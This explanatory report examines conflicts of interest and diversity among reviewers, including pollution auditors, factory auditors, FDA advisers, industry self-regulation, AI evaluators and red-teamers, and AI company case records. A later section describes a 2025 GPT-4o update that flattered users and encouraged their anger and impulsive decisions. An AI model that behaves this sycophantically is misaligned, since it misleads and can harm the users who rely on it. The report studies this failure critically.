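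The choice of flaws could decide the result. If most of them are medical, a team with a doctor will probably win, and if most are security holes, the engineers probably will. To reduce this problem, the researchers could draw the flaws from real incidents and users' complaints, and let people who don't know who is on the teams choose which ones to use. They could also run the same test on AI reviewers, comparing several copies of one model with an equal number of models from different companies.

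These studies show that people from different groups judge some harms differently and that AI models from different companies share many errors. None tested whether a mixed team finds more serious failures than a uniform one that puts in the same effort.

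## Field studies of inspectors and self-regulating industries

Many industries have relied on outside inspectors for decades, and the company being inspected often chooses and pays the inspector, an arrangement that worries critics of AI companies. Researchers can therefore study how inspectors behave when their income really depends on the companies they inspect.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

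*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollution in the plant's waste water and chimneys, then send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

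The rules look strict on paper. Each audit team has four members, who must have degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator recertifies teams every two years and can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

Gujarat had therefore already required a mix of expertise, but regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants under the existing system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. A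 chemist can't detect pollution without a sample, so bad incentives were harming detection as well as reporting.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which left the average unchanged.

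Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks, fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant is legal but does not look suspiciously clean.

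Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. It didn't make everyone honest, since 39 per cent of the new system's particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the rechecks.

The result does not seem to be explained by better auditors, who might have been keener to join the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. A firm could have sent different teams to the two groups of plants, so this doesn't prove that the same individuals changed their behaviour. A similar comparison using the gap between audits and rechecks gave a result in the same direction, but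 it was less certain (p = 0.12).

Both systems required the same disciplines. This mix of expertise did not prevent false reports, and reporting became much more honest without any change to the mix. This is strong evidence that disciplinary diversity is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless, because every team had to meet the same requirement, which left no single-discipline teams for comparison.

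The four disciplines are also closely related. A lawyer or a sociologist might have behaved differently, but would probably have needed the plant's fee just as much. The job also required more honesty than insight, because auditors had a list of pollutants, standard ways to measure them and a legal limit for each. People testing a new AI model often don't know what they are looking for, so a wider range of expertise could help them more than it would have helped the auditors.

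### Which changes mattered

The study made all four changes at once, and its sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and carry on as before. Rechecks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business.

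There is some evidence about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the rechecks, though it doesn't come from random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, even after the researchers allowed for existing trends. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. A government that paid AI evaluators from a common pool but let companies keep choosing them would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

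More honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. These varied so much that, for one measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

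Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because the regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have acted on honest reports only when they expected a serious penalty. An honest report about an AI model may likewise change little if it goes to a body that can't delay the model's release.

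A few extremely dirty plants under the old system partly account for the size of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

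### Who records violations in factories

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case to explain why they studied "social auditors", whom big brands use to check suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

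One of the world's largest social auditing companies gave the researchers its records on condition of anonymity. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. About 70 per cent of the audits were in China, and many of the factories made clothes. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so a simple comparison could mislead if, for example, the company tended to send women to worse factories. The researchers therefore used supplier fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each factory only with itself. Suppose two men audit a factory one year, and a man and a woman audit it the next. If the second team records more violations, the cause can't be the factory's location or industry, because those haven't changed.

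The factory may have changed between audits, though. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a supplier's first audit to 5.4 at its third, so the researchers also adjusted for the number of previous audits, the year and the number of auditors. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes a biased comparison less likely but doesn't rule it out.

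The table gives the average difference in recorded violations linked to each feature, with the others held constant.

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Difference in violations |
|---|---|---|
| All-female team | All-male team | +0.35 |
| Mixed team | All-male team | +0.43 |
| Best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | One course fewer | +0.14 |
| Team includes an auditor who has been before | No returning auditor | −0.28 |
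| Supplier or its agent pays | Buyer pays | −0.55 |

The gender mix of an audit team and who paid for the audit had effects of similar size on the number of violations recorded. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and teams paid by the supplier or its agent recorded 8 per cent fewer than teams paid by the buyer. The two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to tell which factor matters more. Both effects remained in a check limited to audits with at least two auditors and in another that left out each supplier's first audit. In those checks, the effects of training and of returning auditors became smaller and could have been due to chance.

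This is some of the best evidence that the make-up of a team affects real inspections, but it supports including women more strongly than it supports mixing men and women. Mixed teams recorded only about 0.1 more violations than all-female teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The records also provide little evidence about disciplinary diversity. Having someone with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference, and even on the main estimate, it would take about seven extra auditing courses to find one more violation.

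### What a higher count means

Nobody rechecked these factories as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so the recorded violations may not all be real, and a team that records more may be more thorough or just fussier. The count also gives every violation equal weight. A locked emergency exit can trap people in a fire, but it adds no more to the count than a poorly stocked first-aid box. Short and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of a better audit, which is reasonable if auditors are usually too lenient, but an average increase of half a violation could reflect serious problems or trivial ones.

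It is also unclear why women recorded more. They may notice more. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that women tend to take in a wider range of evidence, and social auditors told them that female factory workers talk more openly to female auditors. Or women may be stricter about reporting what they see, so a man and a woman might both see a blocked aisle but only the woman would write it down. Short and colleagues also cite research finding that women in bureaucracies follow rules more closely than men, possibly because women can rely less on personal authority.

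If the second explanation is right, demographic diversity can improve reporting as well as detection. But that wouldn't show that diversity weakens a conflict of interest. The gap between supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits would also have to be smaller for teams with women, and the published results don't include that comparison.

Returning auditors could also be lenient for mixed reasons. An auditor who knows the managers may be reluctant to embarrass them, or she may look only where she looked last time. Sending someone new would help with both problems, which is one reason Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of their findings, Short, Toffel and Hugill also say that their results support the argument that companies should not pay their own auditors.

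The effect of payment looks small next to the change in Gujarat, possibly because the buyer in the supply chains usually kept control, deciding which factories to audit and who would pay. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, a supplier might pay for an audit without being free to shop around for a lenient auditor. Who chooses the reviewer may therefore matter more than who pays. This is only a guess, since the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once and the two studies measured different outcomes.

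*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), by the same researchers, found that suppliers were more likely to improve after an audit if they faced outside pressure to comply in their own country, if the buyer took a cooperative approach or if the auditors were highly trained. Training helped more when the buyer was cooperative, but had no measurable effect on suppliers that already faced outside pressure. An expert auditor may be able to show a willing factory how to fix a problem, in which case expertise can help at the action stage too.

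### Drug companies and their reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold, often asks committees of outside advisers to vote on a drug. Most members are scientists, but the committees also include patient and consumer representatives. Some members have financial ties to drug companies.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used data on 1,379 committee members to examine whether financial ties to drug companies were associated with favourable votes. Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. The Milbank Quarterly, which published the research, said in a press release that there seemed to be no such bias among members with ties to several companies. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later told a conference that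 a tie to the sponsor may make a favourable vote roughly 10 percentage points more likely overall, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

Ties to several competitors might cancel out, because what helps one company may hurt another. If so, an AI evaluator with five clients may judge each of them more fairly than an evaluator with one, though it could still hesitate to publish findings that would damage the whole industry. But the evidence is correlational, and a scientist may have chosen to work with only one company because she already thought its drug was promising.

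Other research is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, describes the evidence linking members' financial ties to their votes as mixed, and some of the studies it covers found no significant link. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, point out that scientists who work with industry may have more relevant expertise. Excluding them may therefore leave a committee with less expertise.

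The link is stronger for members of the public who speak at the meetings. In the systematic review, speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. If half of the speakers without conflicts supported a drug, those ratios would mean that 75 to 86 per cent of speakers with conflicts did. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that speakers disclosed a conflict in 43 per cent of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. The true share may be higher, because the FDA encourages disclosure but doesn't require it.

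Many of these conflicts consisted of help with travel and lodging. A company that pays for a grateful patient's flight affects which patients the committee hears from, even if it doesn't change her opinion. An AI company could have the same effect on a public consultation by inviting only satisfied users.

Even the people who fill seats reserved for patients and consumers may not be independent. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that some have ties to groups that drug companies help to fund, and that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' ties. A government that adds members of the public to an AI safety panel would need to ask who funds the organisations they have ties to.

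The committees can only advise. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* shows that the FDA usually followed its advisers from 2010 to 2021. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than the advisers to favour approval. When it approved a drug they had voted against, it usually did so without convening them again. It also consulted fewer committees over time.

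### The chemical industry's promise to behave

Companies sometimes write safety rules together and promise to follow them. The American chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a deadly chemical accident damaged the industry's reputation. The programme set codes of practice for how members should manage environmental, health and safety risks. In a book from the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observes that such codes have emerged in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

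*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways a programme like this can go wrong. Dirty companies may join to benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones (adverse selection). Members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard). Companies that do nothing may still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding). None of these problems comes from a lack of knowledge about chemicals, so hiring a wider range of experts would not solve them.

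Responsible Care was a good test because the association was powerful but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members who broke its rules. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether shared norms and pressure from other members would make companies behave better, as supporters of self-regulation expected, or whether companies would take advantage of the lack of penalties, as critics expected. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry body's influence, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

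In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the chemical industry had become cleaner, but mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency.

King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective self-regulation programmes have some outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He says the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance, and they have forums for discussing problems and writing new rules. He adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to improve. If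 so, the programme improved partly because two academics outside the industry's control had published an unflattering study of it.

A wider range of expertise could help most in King's forums, since people from other fields might notice risks that the existing rules leave out. But a member company could still ignore any new rules unless someone outside the industry could check what it did and penalize it for breaking them.

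## Surveys of who evaluates AI and what they examine

Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, reviewers of AI systems have no agreed list of what to measure, so a risk can go unexamined even if everyone involved is honest. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outside assessments typically concentrate on technical performance or on particular risks, such as bias or chemical and biological weapons. There is little consensus on what these assessments should cover, or on how developers should publish the results and act on them. Some researchers have counted published evaluations to see which topics get attention, and others have interviewed the people who do the work.

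### Topics that developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers publish about their own models with what outsiders publish. They collected the documents that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They then scored how much detail each source gave on seven topics. On bias, for example, a source got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 if it only mentioned checking for bias, 2 if it gave a test result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail for a reader to understand the test.

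Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The table shows how often developers left out each topic when they released a model, and compares Google's release reports with outside evaluations of its models. Google is a favourable example because its reports averaged higher than any other developer's.

| Topic | Release reports that leave it out (all developers) | Google's own average | Outsiders' average for Google's models |
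|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Labour conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.7 | No evaluations |

Across all developers, the gap was widest for unequal performance and privacy, and narrowest for financial cost. Reuel and colleagues report a gap on all seven topics, but their data include no outside evaluations of labour conditions, so the comparison covers only six.

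Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Developers got a zero for each topic they skipped, while outsiders were scored only on topics they had studied. Without the zeros, the published figures imply an average of about 1.7 for developers' release reports, still well below 2.64. The researchers also accepted outsiders' papers found through searches only if they had passed peer review, and peer reviewers usually require a description of the methods. The scores measure detail rather than quality, so a full description of a badly designed test could get a 3.

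Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports by developers and evaluators such as METR because those reports covered other risks, including biosecurity. The low scores therefore don't show that developers neglect safety testing in general.

Developers have disclosed less over time. The average for environmental cost fell from about 1.7 for the 17 models released in 2022 to 0.2 for the 47 released in the first nine months of 2025, and the average for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Reuel and colleagues also saw declines within companies, so the arrival of new, less careful companies does not seem to be the only cause. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its first two generations of Llama models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the sample. Bias reporting recovered in the third quarter of 2025 to its highest level in over two years, though that figure is based on only 11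 models.

### Why developers leave topics out

In September and October 2025, the researchers interviewed five people from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society group. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. An interviewee from a university thought companies pay more attention to toxic outputs than to bias because toxic outputs threaten their reputation more.

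Others gave reasons that had less to do with image. They said most of the topics lack good tests, new tests take a lot of time to design, and some organisations don't have the staff.

More expertise would help with some of these problems but not others. Several developers published environmental figures a few years ago, so the industry knows how to produce them. Hiring an environmental scientist would not make a company publish them. On privacy and labour conditions, Reuel and colleagues blame a lack of reliable methods, and specialists might be able to supply them. These explanations come from ten people the researchers found through their own contacts, so they are a better guide to possible motives than to how common each one is.

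The published documents can't settle the question either. If a report leaves out privacy, the company may never have tested for it, or may have tested and withheld the result.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias by asking it questions. But its answers don't reveal how many people labelled its training data, what the developer paid them or how much electricity the training used. An expert on working conditions therefore has little to examine unless the developer shares its records.

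Reuel and colleagues found nine outside evaluations of the environmental impact of models from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its models for anyone to download, and none for Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose the zip code of their data centres, which makes this impact harder to estimate. Because evaluators need such information, *Frontier AI Auditing* includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit.

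Outsiders also tend to study popular models, so people who rely on a little-known model may find that nobody independent has examined it. American models received the most outside evaluations, followed by Chinese ones.

Developers sometimes publish missing evaluation results later. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out about 18 months after the model, too late for anyone who wanted them when deciding whether to use it.

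### Who does the red teaming

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

A few had worked with such experts on other projects, including one who had collaborated with biologists on drug discovery. Some thought similar help would improve red teaming. One said it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate. He also thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists.

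Their training seems to have shaped what they looked for. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that break the model. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, in which a tester sends one message and judges one reply. That approach would miss a dosing error that appears only in long conversations. But the three who studied longer conversations were computer scientists too, so a team could correct this weakness without hiring from another field.

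Ten of the 22 reused existing collections of prompts, so they usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One found that most of the 100-plus harmful actions in a popular collection were rewordings of the same action. Reviewers who work from the same list will tend to miss the same failures, even if one is a doctor and another an engineer.

The interviews provide little evidence about the teams inside AI companies or government institutes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for participants on websites where researchers share data and code, where they would tend to find computer scientists. They identified 107 suitable people, ranked them by measures such as downloads and citations, and invited 76. Only three of the 16 they invited from industry took part. Some company exercises do draw on other professions. For example, Google DeepMind had doctors and fact-checkers rate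 conversations for STAR. Still, the researchers started with the people whose work was most downloaded and cited, so a narrow range of expertise among those people could affect many others' tests.

### Ties between evaluators and developers

Universities and companies often produce red-teaming data together. Of the 107 datasets and code collections that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from collaborations between universities and companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. Companies were involved in about half. Working with a company on a dataset is a weaker tie than being paid by it to review its model, but a researcher who hopes for another collaboration may still hesitate to embarrass the company.

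Academics who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. One of the 22 said OpenAI had cut off his lab's access because the lab's red teaming, which necessarily produced harmful content, broke the company's terms of use.

Companies also pay some outside testers directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one such arrangement at Google DeepMind. The testers chose their own methods and the company paid them for their time, but the company's own staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

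Some people who study evaluators also have ties to AI development. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of their research group contributed to models or evaluations in the sample. One of the project's advisers receives research funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. Alvarado Garcia works for IBM, which develops AI models. Both papers criticize current practice, so there is no obvious sign that these ties softened their criticism.

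None of these studies counted how many evaluators own shares in a developer or used to work for one. Such a count would be easier if evaluators disclosed their conflicts of interest, as they would under the template in *Audit Cards*.

### What experts expect from outside audits

Support for outside review is widespread, even within the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outside assessors can offer specialist expertise and independent methods, though it argues they cannot replace internal teams, who know their own systems well. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviewed 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risks and found that 12 included testing and auditing, more than any other type of proposal. The review warns that a proposal's popularity doesn't necessarily reflect its importance.

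Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it. Almost two-thirds put such audits among their ten preferred measures.

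However, the researchers told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by a competent regulator. This assumption sets aside much of the problem of self-policing. The law required audits in Gujarat too, but they were unreliable while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Some of the experts raised this problem themselves, writing that audits depend on the auditor's independence and expertise and that internal assessments may be biased towards release.

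The sample may also have been skewed towards people who favour audits. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of those who took part, while AI safety specialists made up 38 per cent of the final sample. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. Respondents also rated measures against all four risks, including risks outside their own field.

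A more recent survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found that regulatory capture was among the top concerns of 350 experts. If they are right to worry, the competent regulator that Uuk and colleagues asked people to imagine may be hard to create.

These surveys measure what people expect, and expert opinion is not evidence that audits reduce harm. The experts may be right, but they were judging mandatory audits under hypothetical conditions.

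### Whether more coverage would prevent harm

Coverage studies can show which topics go unexamined in public, but not whether examining them would have prevented harm. A company could add children's doses to its tests, publish the dosing error in full and release the health chatbot anyway. Its score for detail would rise from 0 to 3, but children would still get the wrong dose. Another company might fix the error without publishing anything, and its score would stay at 0.

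Researchers could learn more by collecting complaints and incidents after models are released, then checking whether anyone had examined that type of failure beforehand and whether the examination had led the developer to change anything. If models with detailed privacy tests leaked less personal data than similar models without them, the tests might be part of the reason. But careful companies probably do more testing and take more precautions of other kinds, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of the tests.

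Choosing topics at random would reduce this problem. If outside evaluators have time to examine only five of ten topics for each model, they could pick the five by lot. Researchers could then compare the harm users later suffer on the examined topics with the harm on the others. Any difference would depend on both the evaluators' skill and what the developer did with their findings.

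## Case records from AI companies

Nobody has run that experiment, but AI companies have left records of what happened after particular reviewers raised a concern. These records can show at which step a concern got lost, and sometimes why.

### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced an expert council to advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports eight members, but OpenAI's own page names only six. They include a professor of psychology, a cognitive neuroscientist, a former paediatrician and a computer scientist who studies mental health. OpenAI chose the members, and its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company remains responsible for its decisions.

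Hours after that announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature that became known as "adult mode". He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

By the time the council met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026, its members had already expressed strong reservations and the company had decided to go ahead anyway. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children could get access to the X-rated chats. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said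 OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, a repost of a news report from the council's launch, none of the members specialised in suicide prevention. If so, their expertise in related fields was enough for them to recognise the danger.

The worry about children had some basis, because the age-estimation software OpenAI planned to use to keep them out was at one point classifying about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let up to 12 million of them through, though many would not have looked for erotica. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10 per cent, but describes it as the share of all users the software could misclassify.

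A spokeswoman for OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The feature would produce only text, which she described as smut rather than pornography. She added that OpenAI trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships, had hired mental health experts and had a plan to monitor long-term effects. Some staff also thought a ban relied on the same logic that had once made LGBT topics taboo. The dispute was therefore partly about how much risk adults should be free to take, a question on which psychologists have no special authority.

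Internal documents show that OpenAI's own staff, like the council, had identified risks such as compulsive use and emotional over-reliance. These risks were also reported, at least inside the company. The failure in January was in acting on them.

In early March, OpenAI delayed the launch, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month, The Next Web reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely and would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content remained.

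The council may deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. Its engineers had trouble preventing the models from describing illegal acts. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with little upside, and it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes the decision as one of several retreats from consumer products within a few days, when business customers looked more profitable. The Journal's story also appeared between the delay and the decision to shelve the product, so publicity may have influenced OpenAI more than the council's private advice did.

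OpenAI has taken advice from council members on other matters. It consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages it sends to parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In each case, the experts helped improve a safeguard that OpenAI already wanted to build, whereas with adult mode they told the company not to launch a product.

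Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode, lost her job in January. TechSpot reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issues she had raised. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she denies the accusation. Because the facts are disputed, her case is not good evidence about how OpenAI treats dissent.

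### Psychiatrists test the teenagers' version

OpenAI's age check came up again after the company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, sent the chatbot over 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. On 7 October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

Three child psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts about mental health and decided that 201 should trigger a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the older version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33 per cent of those cases and the new one in 23 per cent. The share of replies that mentioned a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* describes a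 separate test in which testers used accounts registered to adults to send 982 prompts full of signs that the user was a teenager. Some gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teenagers' version.

Testers also spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on accounts linked to a parent's. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that parents received only a handful of alerts, while Engadget describes a test in which they received none. OpenAI responded that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it is a less convincing explanation for the hotline numbers, because ChatGPT gives those in its replies to the teenager.

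If the results hold up, detection and public reporting both succeeded here. OpenAI first responded by disputing them, and it is too early to know whether it will also change the product. The testers didn't need the company's permission because they could use ordinary accounts.

The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, but this does not seem to have made the institute lenient. The institute also has a reason to be strict, because Common Sense Media sponsored a new California law on the same safeguards and a damning report strengthens the case for that law.

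OpenAI already had experts on young people's mental health on its council, and psychiatrists in a separate network of clinicians who help test ChatGPT. These experts may have missed the weakness, never seen the final version, or reported the problem and been overruled. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and only the first would call for more expertise.

### An update that flattered users

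On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and in early May published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new model at length to see whether anything seems wrong. In this case, some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured it.

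These doubts were vague, but the model had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers noticed a symptom but did not identify the problem. They reported the symptom, and the managers overruled them. A psychologist might have recognised the flattery and explained why it was dangerous, which would have made the warning harder to dismiss. Users' approval was bound to be a poor guide to this fault, since people often enjoy flattery, but it was also the measure that mattered most to the business. Asking more people made the system look safer, as it did when the crowd passed conversations that safety experts had called unsafe.

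OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. The promise gives more power to reviewers the company already had, and the new tests make sycophancy easier to detect, but none of the changes gives anyone outside the company a say in whether to launch.

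### Two ethics boards that broke down

In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to provide diverse perspectives on ethical questions about AI. The members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a mathematician and a former diplomat. Google also appointed Kay Coles James, who ran a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company.

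Over 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James from the council because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

ATEAC therefore failed before it reached the first step. The case shows how difficult it can be to agree on who belongs in a diverse group of reviewers, though it hardly tests whether such a group finds more problems. Under Helen Longino's theory, all qualified members have equal authority, but Google's employees and managers disagreed about who was qualified. If Google had left out conservatives to avoid the protest, others could have called the council one-sided.

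Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had more success with its ethics board at first. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. One of the board's main reasons was that the technology was not yet reliable enough, so the advice also made commercial sense.

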